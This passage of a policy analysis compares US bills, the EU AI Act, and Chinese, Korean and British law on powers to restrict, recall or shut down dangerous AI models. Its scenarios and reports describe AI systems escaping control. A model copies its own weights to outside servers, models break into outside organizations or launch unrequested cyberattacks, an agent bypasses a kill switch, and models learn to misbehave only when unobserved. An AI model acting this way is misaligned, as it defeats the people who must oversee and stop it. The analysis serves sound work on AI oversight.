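| 1533 | A Defense Department team writes a framework for assessing AI models, and the department then assesses its major systems | Framework due June 1, 2027; assessments due January 1, 2028 |
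| 1535 | Senior defense officials plan for AI more advanced than any existing system | Committee due April 1, 2026; report due January 31, 2027; committee ends December 31, 2027 |
| 6601 | The NSA publishes guidance on protecting AI from hostile states | None |

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, the act's closest equivalent to a planning body for advanced AI. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing systems that approach artificial general intelligence. It must also consider how people could override AI and develop ways to defend against adversaries' use of AI. The committee's job is to prepare the Defense Department, so it has no specific duty to plan for an American company losing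 control of a model.

The committee needs to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the department had set it up. The law didn't require the department to announce the committee, so it may still have met the April deadline. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, and more requests like this would probably help, because busy officials can easily leave such a committee to their subordinates.

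Section 1513 could do more to protect models, because it leads to binding rules for companies. The strictest requirements must protect models about as well as national security systems are protected. But they cover only AI that the department acquires, so a laboratory could guard the model it sells to the Pentagon and leave a more capable research model less secure. The department must also weigh security against the cost of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", which suggests he might put speed first.

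The assessments under Section 1533 have a similar gap because the definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users in the department and systems still in research or testing. Some of the most powerful models could fall into both groups.

The act also requires tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), these exercises concern the organization and command of cyber operations. An exercise about a runaway commercial model would be easy to add, and it might quickly raise the question of which official could order a shutdown.

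Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by December 1, 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The drafts include AI provisions on autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' capabilities. Negotiators were also considering tighter limits on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. None of those measures would let an official stop an American company's model.

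A separate bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the NSA's AI Security Center more functions. It also has a section on reviewing AI vulnerabilities under the process the government uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws it has found.

### Biological emergencies

If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, shutting down the model won't stop the outbreak. Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on this problem in July 2023. One would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess how AI could help people develop biological weapons, and the other would have required it to write a strategy for responding to AI threats to public health. Neither would have given the department power over AI developers, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

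Existing health law doesn't provide a clear power to shut down AI models. During a declared public health emergency, the Department of Health and Human Services can release money and waive certain rules for 90 days at a time, but these powers were designed for disease and disaster. The department can also make rules to stop infections from spreading. The Supreme Court read that power narrowly in 2021, when it ended the federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, so the power would be a weak basis for shutting down a model.

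Early warning could save lives even if the government can't shut a model down. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department could pass a report about a model's biological capabilities to health officials, who could check their vaccine stocks and alert laboratories before anyone fell ill.

### A report of a runaway model

Suppose Congress has enacted all the pending bills in this section and their rules are in effect. On Monday, a developer tells the Commerce Department that an unreleased model has copied its own weights to a cloud company's servers and is running there beyond the developer's control.

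Commerce can share the report with the FBI, the NSA and Homeland Security the same day. By Wednesday it must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. If the developer left out important facts, Commerce can subpoena the missing information, but only to check that the developer met its reporting duty. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran and Whitesides help lead, also plans to assess the causes of such incidents, but it has no power to compel answers.

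NIST's tests could help experts estimate what the model can do, if the developer gives them access to its copy. The NSA's guidance could help the developer close the route through which the weights got out. The Defense Department could disconnect its own systems if they used a related model.

None of these laws would let an official order the developer to turn off its remaining copies or the cloud company to shut down the servers. Both would probably cooperate in a case as clear as this one, but they might not if the developer insisted it had regained control.

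The FBI might also be able to get a warrant to remove escaped model weights from private servers. In 2021, a federal court allowed it to remove hackers' malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without first asking the owners. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred, which could be hard to show if no person intended the model to escape.

Under the law in force in early December 2026, Commerce might never receive Monday's report, because no AI-specific federal statute requires a developer to send one. A 2015 law that set up voluntary sharing of cyberthreat information also expired on January 30, and Congress was still considering whether to renew it in April, according to the Congressional Research Service.

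### Does preparation replace the harder decision?

Officials can use an emergency power much more easily and effectively if they have prepared. An office that had spent a year reading incident reports and testing models could probably meet the FRONTIER Act's 45-day deadline for a final order. An office without that experience might let a dangerous model back online because it couldn't prove its case, or shut down a safe one because it misunderstood the evidence.

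The opposing argument is that preparation lets Congress look busy while it avoids deciding who can stop a powerful company. The enacted provisions give this some support, since Congress turned the NSA playbook into guidance with no deadline and created a steering committee with no staff. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees can do more to send Congress a signal than to prompt action. But *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the committee as a success.

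For at least three sponsors, preparatory bills didn't replace the harder decision about emergency powers. Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill built on voluntary standards in April, and by July each was leading a bill with an emergency power. Moran went from a bill on incident reports to one on shutdown orders in four weeks. But Congress as a whole has enacted only preparatory measures, so it remains reasonable to worry that they will replace that decision there.

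Reporting dangers to officials who have no clear power to address them also carries a risk, because they would be tempted to stretch an older law, as Commerce did in June. H.R. 9477 could make this more common by sending Commerce many more reports. That is a good reason to pass an emergency power with proper limits alongside the bill, rather than keep officials uninformed.

If Congress can agree only on reporting, H.R. 9477 would still be worth passing. Developers would have to send updates on what they were doing to reduce the danger. After a year or two, Congress would have a record of how often companies stopped dangerous models on their own or kept them running.

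## Powers abroad to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers to take AI models off the European market, and it can fine those that refuse. Chinese and South Korean officials can also order companies to suspend AI services, while British ministers have resisted proposals to give them a shutdown power. As far as the public record shows, none of these authorities had stopped a model for fear of a catastrophe by early December.

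### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of that term. The risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

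Under Article 51, a model can enter this group in two ways. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold as in Sanders's bill. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and how many people and businesses use it. Designation lets the Commission act on a dangerous model that took less computing to train, which the FRONTIER Act would not let the Commerce Department do.

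A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model before its training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission is concerned about, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. For models on the market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

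### From an alert to a recall

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can alert its AI Office, which enforces these rules. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90* says the panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority must approve an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel would need 31 votes. Getting those votes could take time, but the Commission can also act without an alert.

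The Commission usually starts with an information request under Article 91. It can ask for the documents the Act requires developers to prepare, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators.

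If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also go straight to an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives. It can then appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a developer that refuses access can be fined.

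Article 93 sets out what the Commission can request next. The text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, includes the power to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that developers build on models, but the same meanings fit models reasonably well:

- **Restriction** limits the supply of a model, for example to customers whom the developer has vetted. The Act doesn't define it.
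- **Withdrawal** stops a model that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.
- **Recall** applies to customers who already have the model. The developer gets it back, takes it out of service or disables it.

Withdrawal and recall are almost the same for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can stop answering requests from Europe. If the weights have been published, the model can be withdrawn but not recalled.

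The Commission can also request milder measures. It can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documentation, or to reduce a systemic risk. It can request a risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't attach that condition to a recall, so the Commission could, if the article is read literally, recall a model without evaluating it, as long as the recall was "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so judges would probably ask why the Commission had skipped both the evaluation and the milder measure.

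Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way, since a company would rather choose its own fix than have its model taken off the market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three percent is about 11 days of turnover. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, sets no daily penalty, so a company that earned enough from Europe might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling the model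 while it fought the case.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the developer could also challenge a request to withdraw or recall its model.

### Why this is market regulation

These powers are part of a system for keeping unsafe products off the European market. The Commission asks the developer to act and can punish it for refusing, but Article 93 does not let officials shut down the model themselves. The Act also does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

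In principle, the Commission could request a model's withdrawal on the day it learned of a danger. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before officials act against it. If the matter is too urgent for that, officials can act first and hear the company afterward. The structured dialogue is also optional. Without an evaluation, however, the Commission might struggle to defend the request in court.

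The Commission also has powers over finished products. Mondaq reports that the AI Office oversees systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would include a chatbot. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over those systems. As a last resort against a serious risk, such an authority can require internet companies to block access to a website. If a developer refused to withdraw its chatbot, a block could cut off users in Europe, except those who disguised their location.

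Even a successful withdrawal from the European market might not stop the harm, because the model could keep running in an American data center. If it had escaped its developer's control, it could go on attacking European hospitals from there. Withdrawal works best when the danger comes from European customers using the model.

#### Training and internal use

The Act's coverage is weakest inside companies, where the July breach began. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another provision excludes testing and development before release from the whole Act.

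Other parts of the Act support a broader reading. Developers of systemic-risk models must deal with risks from the models' "development", and the Act's preamble, in discussing purely internal use, states that these models should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company has released a model, the Commission could argue that reducing the risk means pausing further training of that model or limiting what the company's staff do with it. The argument is much weaker for a research model that the company never meant to release. The explicit powers to restrict, withdraw and recall all concern supply to the market, so they don't obviously let the Commission stop a training run.

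TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* describes the EU approach as continuous testing and monitoring, with no mention of "a red button" in Article 55. That is fair to Article 55 but omits Article 93, which is close to a red button for the European market.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date is more likely. Mätzler represents developers before the regulator.

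One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI *system*, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for not responding.

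The Commission didn't say who received the safety requests, but Euronews reported on October 14 that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

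Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's defense is stronger for the unreleased research model mainly responsible for its breach, but the Commission could instead ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved. It could also reasonably ask whether OpenAI's commercial models were secure enough if another model had broken into the company's research systems. The Commission's case against Anthropic would likewise be stronger if the model involved was already on sale in Europe.

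A Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. Those environments would make evaluations under Article 92 much more practical.

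By early December, the Commission had used its power to ask questions, but no public account shows that it had evaluated a model, issued a fine or requested a model's withdrawal. The rest of its powers over models remained untested. The Commission is willing to penalize large American companies under other laws, and in July it fined Google €890 million for breaking the EU's rules on digital markets. That fine is little evidence of how quickly it could judge the danger of a new AI model.

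### China: broad powers, mostly used on content

Chinese officials can suspend an AI service more easily than the Commission can withdraw a model. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to stop generating illegal content, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to fix a violation or if the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can have other organizations block a foreign service that breaks Chinese law.

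These measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a laboratory's unreleased model.

The Cybersecurity Law lets officials suspend a company's business, close its website or app, or revoke its permits for certain violations. They can also require a "network operator" to take technical and other necessary measures to contain a security incident. "Network operator" includes anyone who owns or manages a network, so it probably covers an AI company with its own computing cluster, even one with no customers. An order to disconnect an escaping research model would fit this wording well. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area to protect national security or public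 order.

An amended version of the law took effect in January 2026. It mentions AI for the first time and calls for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but the AI provision creates no new power to stop a model.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional relationships with users. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft would have required providers to carry out safety assessments and to step in when a user threatened suicide. It would also have let officials order a provider to suspend its service for a serious violation or a refusal to correct one. The draft was aimed at emotional dependence and harmful content, which have little to do with a model attacking computer networks.

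#### The national emergency plan

In February 2025, China's government published a revised national emergency plan that includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan mainly assigns responsibilities and doesn't set out a procedure for shutting down a model. The legal authority to do so would have to come from other laws, such as the Emergency Response Law.

After an accident, that law lets governments restrict the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. During a public security emergency, they can take control of equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area. Officials could probably use these powers to cut off a data center, but they would first have to treat the AI incident as one of the law's four types of emergency: a natural disaster, an accident, a public health emergency or a public security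 emergency. A blackout caused by a model would easily qualify, but a model only hiding its abilities from its developer would not.

#### Suspensions in practice

Chinese officials have often used their ordinary powers. The Cyberspace Administration said in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. In 2024, officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing website's text generation for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content. Both cases show that officials can quickly stop a small consumer service, but there is no public record of them halting a frontier model over a catastrophic risk.

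China's regulator can act quickly, but there are few checks on its power to suspend models. Companies can sue government agencies, but a technology company that depends on official approval has good reason not to. The regulator that judges a model's safety also polices political speech, so it could suspend an honest chatbot as easily as a dangerous one.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT order a company to stop or correct a violation. The minister can investigate a suspected violation or a complaint, demand documents from the company and send officials to inspect its premises. Before issuing an order, the minister must find that the company has broken one of the Act's rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated content or to manage the risks of a high-impact system.

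Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree defines these systems by a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and other criteria. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the minister could order it to do one. Ordering the developer to suspend the system in the meantime would be harder to defend. The power covers measures needed to stop or correct "the violation", and the developer could argue that doing the assessment would correct it.

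If a developer followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the minister would have no violation to stop. The Act also defines AI companies as those that provide AI or products that use it, so it probably would not cover a laboratory that provides neither.

The fine for disobeying an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too little to make a large AI company switch off a profitable model. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and said that during this grace period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The minister's power over a frontier developer therefore depends mainly on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the government. There is no public record of the minister using this power against a frontier model.

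### Britain: shutdown proposals without a statute

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. In 2026, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services and extends them to data centers.

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first version, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or AI systems. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in a computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve severe harm to human life, large-scale disruption of essential services or serious damage to national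 security.

The amendment would have done more to prepare data centers for a shutdown order than most of the American bills do to prepare developers. It would have required operators to have the equipment to carry out an order, maintain secure communication channels with the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

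The amendment's definition of an AI system "used or deployed" by a data center was too narrow, though, because it covered only systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a test and attacked a hospital probably wouldn't have qualified. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which backed the amendment, said it would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But as written, it would have helped only after a released system had contributed to a network failure. Sobel could have fixed this by dropping the requirement that the system already be available.

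Eleven MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported the amendment, but the government didn't endorse it. The House of Commons debated it on June 16 alongside many other amendments, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It evidently wasn't added to the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system.

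The government resisted that amendment too, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. TechRadar reports that the government rejected the proposal and also argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, and many of the models that British people use run on foreign servers. But it isn't a good reason to leave ministers without a power over data centers in Britain, because shutting one down would help if a model running there was attacking the power grid.

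#### What the government offered instead

On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation will set out the details. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He wanted it to cover near misses too. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister said he might have to write to her.

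Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even on that reading, the government would gain a power to investigate, closer to Articles 91 and 92 of the EU Act than to Article 93.

Part 4 of the bill may be more useful in an emergency. It would let the Secretary of State direct regulated bodies in the interests of national security. The bill would make larger data centers regulated bodies, so a minister could perhaps direct one to disconnect a dangerous model. An operator might object that Parliament had considered an explicit AI shutdown power and left it out, but a national security direction would be hard to resist in a crisis.

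Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws aren't enough, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities or let officials seize property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they last no more than 30 days. These powers could probably cover a data center. Governments have been very reluctant to use them, and didn't use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers might act too late in a fast-moving AI incident.

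In early December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as upcoming. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just called for international agreement on four safeguards, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and "step in". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The announcement didn't include a British power to shut down a model.

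## What must happen before an order can issue

The wording of a trigger largely decides whether an emergency order can come in time. The American proposals and the foreign laws use five kinds of trigger: harm that has already happened, a prediction that harm is coming, a model's behavior, a developer's breach of a rule, and the amount of computing used in training.

Officials can fairly easily check whether a death toll or computing threshold has been reached, but a death toll comes too late and computing power is a poor measure of danger. Triggers based on predictions or a model's behavior let officials act earlier, but there is more room to dispute whether they have been met.

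| Law or proposal | Trigger | Internal use | Unreleased models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft (2024) | Predicted harm | Yes | Yes | Only copies that agents can find |
| Romney bill (2024) | Predicted harm, found in a review before release | No | Once the developer plans a release | Before publication only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Breach of a rule: skipping federal testing | No | Before release | Before publication only |
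| AI Kill Switch Act | Model behavior, or harm already done | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Predicted harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | Only the developer and those acting with it |
| Anthropic's draft | Predicted harm of the same size, if a judge agrees | Unclear | Yes, to block a release | Probably before publication only |
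| SAFE AI Act outline | Predicted harm: "serious and immediate danger" | Open | Open | Open |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Computing line for the pause; dangerous capability for later orders | Further training only, during the pause | Yes | Further training only, during the pause |
| California's November report | Predicted harm or loss of control, if the developer fails to contain it | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
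| EU AI Act | Breach of a rule, or systemic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, though downloaded copies could keep running |
| China | Breach of a rule, or a network security incident | Probably, in an incident | Probably, in an incident | Public services |
| South Korea | Breach of a rule | Only if the company also provides AI | Only if the company also provides AI | Only a provider in breach |
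| Sobel's amendment (Britain) | A network failure, plus a predicted catastrophe | No | No | Copies in British data centers |

The superintelligence bill has two triggers because its pause would do little about finished models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the new department could also order potentially dangerous systems to be disconnected, modified or disabled. That power would cover much of what the pause misses, but only once the department existed.

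The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's tests are broader than its trigger for an order. According to Biometric Update, the tests would check for loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior". A developer that took the tests would have complied with the bill even if the results were alarming.

### Three cases

The July breach, which mainly involved an unreleased research model, is a case of dangerous behavior without catastrophic harm.

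Two hypothetical cases test other parts of the laws. In the theft case, criminals have copied the weights of a model already on sale but haven't yet run it. In the biological case, a developer's tests before release show that a new model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The table gives the likely answer under each law and the wording or condition that decides it.

| Law or proposal | July breach | Stolen weights | Biological test |
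|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft | Yes, if an official "deems" it "necessary" | Yes, on the same words | Yes, on the same words |
| Romney bill | No: internal testing isn't deployment | No: theft isn't deployment by the developer | Yes, if the risk isn't sufficiently mitigated |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No: the trigger is noncompliance | No, for the same reason | Only until the developer complies |
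| AI Kill Switch Act | Disputed: "structured testing" | No: the model itself has done nothing | No: no incident "has occurred" outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly: "foreseeable and material risk" | Probably not: "development, deployment, or internal use" | Probably: "present or impending" |
| Anthropic's draft | Unlikely: size and imminence | Unlikely: imminence | Yes, if release is close |
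| SAFE AI Act outline | Possibly: "serious" | Possibly: "immediate" | Possibly: "immediate" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, if the department considers the model dangerous | Possibly, on the same ground | Yes: a listed precursor of superintelligence |
| California's November report | Until OpenAI contained the model: "cannot or will not" | Possibly, on the same words | No, if the developer holds the model back |
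| EU AI Act | Doubtful for the research model, which was not on the market | Possibly: "necessary and appropriate" | Not before the model reaches the market |
| China | Probably: a security incident | Probably: a security incident | Unlikely before a public release |
| South Korea | Only to stop or correct "the violation" | Same | Same |
| Sobel's amendment | No: the main model wasn't publicly available | No: an AI system didn't cause the failure | No: nothing has failed |

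Only the Center for AI Policy's draft clearly covers all three cases, and it relies on one official's judgment to do so. Every later American proposal with a more precise trigger is unclear about at least one of them.

The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds would be the main obstacle to an order in the July case under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Under California's recommendations, loss of control could be enough for an order without a casualty estimate.

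In the U.S. House of Representatives copy of the FRONTIER Act, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident that the developer must report, even if nobody has been hurt. But an emergency order can restrict only the developer's own development, deployment or internal use, so it could not stop thieves from using stolen weights. The Secretary might be able to stop the company from training a successor on the same badly guarded servers, but only by finding that the training itself posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

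The biological case depends heavily on what the developer plans to do. If it intends to release the model next week, the Secretary of Commerce has a good argument for blocking it. If the developer has already decided to limit access to a few supervised researchers, it can argue that their use doesn't endanger anyone. Romney's bill deals with a planned release most directly, because the government would examine the model for this danger before customers got access. The Kill Switch Act would make the government wait for an incident outside testing, which is a serious weakness when the incident could be an outbreak.

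### The cost of a false alarm

An official can wrongly shut down a safe model or wrongly leave a dangerous one running. A simple rule helps to compare these errors. An order pays when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the order would avert, exceeds the cost of the order:

*p × L > C*

Suppose a model brings in $30 billion in revenue a year. Suspending it for 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act, would cost about $3.7 billion ($30 billion × 45 ÷ 365). These figures are illustrative, and the table is based on the assumption that the order would prevent the whole harm.

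| Order | Revenue lost | Probability needed for a $1 billion harm | Probability needed for a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension for 45 days | $3.7 billion | Does not pay even at 100% | 3.7% |
| Full suspension for 3 days | $247 million | 25% | 0.25% |
| Suspension for 45 days of one feature earning 5% of revenue | $185 million | 18% | 0.18% |

On these figures, a harm just above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would not justify the full 45-day suspension, even if the harm were certain. A three-day suspension might be worthwhile, particularly if officials could use the time to find out whether the danger was real. A small chance of a very large disaster, such as a pandemic, could justify the longest suspension. The rule therefore supports short or narrow orders when the evidence is weak, and longer ones as the evidence improves or the possible loss grows.

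Lost revenue can overstate the cost to society. If customers switch to a rival's model, much of the money moves to another company and the work still gets done. The developer also saves electricity and computing power while the model is off.

Revenue can also understate the cost, because customers often value a service at more than they pay for it. A hospital might pay a few thousand dollars a month for a system whose sudden failure delays treatment for hundreds of patients. The disruption can outlast the order, too. In June, Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on the 30th, but Anthropic restored access only on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

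Deaths are harder to put on the same scale. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing 51 deaths would be worth about $660 million. On that measure, 51 certain deaths wouldn't justify the full suspension in the example. Most people would probably reject that conclusion, and I don't think a statute should require officials to follow the formula mechanically. The formula is more useful for checking whether a narrower order would prevent the same harm.

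### What an official would know

Officials would rely largely on tests to estimate the probability of harm, and tests of the newest models have serious limits. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Above that, an official couldn't tell from the measurement how much more capable a new model was than the last one.

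A model may also behave dangerously only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a cyberattack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, The Next Web reported in September. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, which means a tester who ran it ten times would have about an even chance of seeing no attack. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so an official would still have to judge how the released product would behave.

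Training can make incident reports less reliable as evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, argues that today's misbehaving models are "loud" and don't hide it well. If developers train models against the misbehavior they detect, the models may learn to misbehave only when nobody is watching. A drop in incident reports could then mean that a model is safer or that it hides its misbehavior better.

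An official therefore needs records from ordinary use as well as test scores, and the FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no power to subpoena them. The Canary post suggests a permanent investigative body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. The nearest equivalent for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. A body created by Congress would be harder to abolish and could build the expertise an official needs in an emergency.

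Senators were discussing another remedy in September. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would give Commerce evidence before an emergency, and officials would have a reason to look more closely at a developer that couldn't produce the proof.

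### Behavior or casualty counts

Under a behavioral trigger, officials must establish what a model did, which is usually easier than predicting how many people it might kill. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official could treat the incident as interference with a shutdown if it happened outside testing, while the FRONTIER Act would require the official to connect it to a possible catastrophe.

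The Canary post points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, but the Act's emergency power applies only to catastrophic risks. The government could learn about a loss of control over a model within days and still have no power to act on it.

The case against behavioral triggers is that every large model sometimes does something its developer didn't intend. If that is enough for an order, officials can choose which company to punish and find a suitable incident afterward. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this concern is realistic. At a March hearing, Judge Rita Lin said the government's measures "don't really seem to be tailored to the stated national security concern", Fortune (2026) reports. If the Pentagon distrusted Claude, she said, it could stop using it. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence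 and Other Developments* reports that two days later she found the measures likely unlawful.

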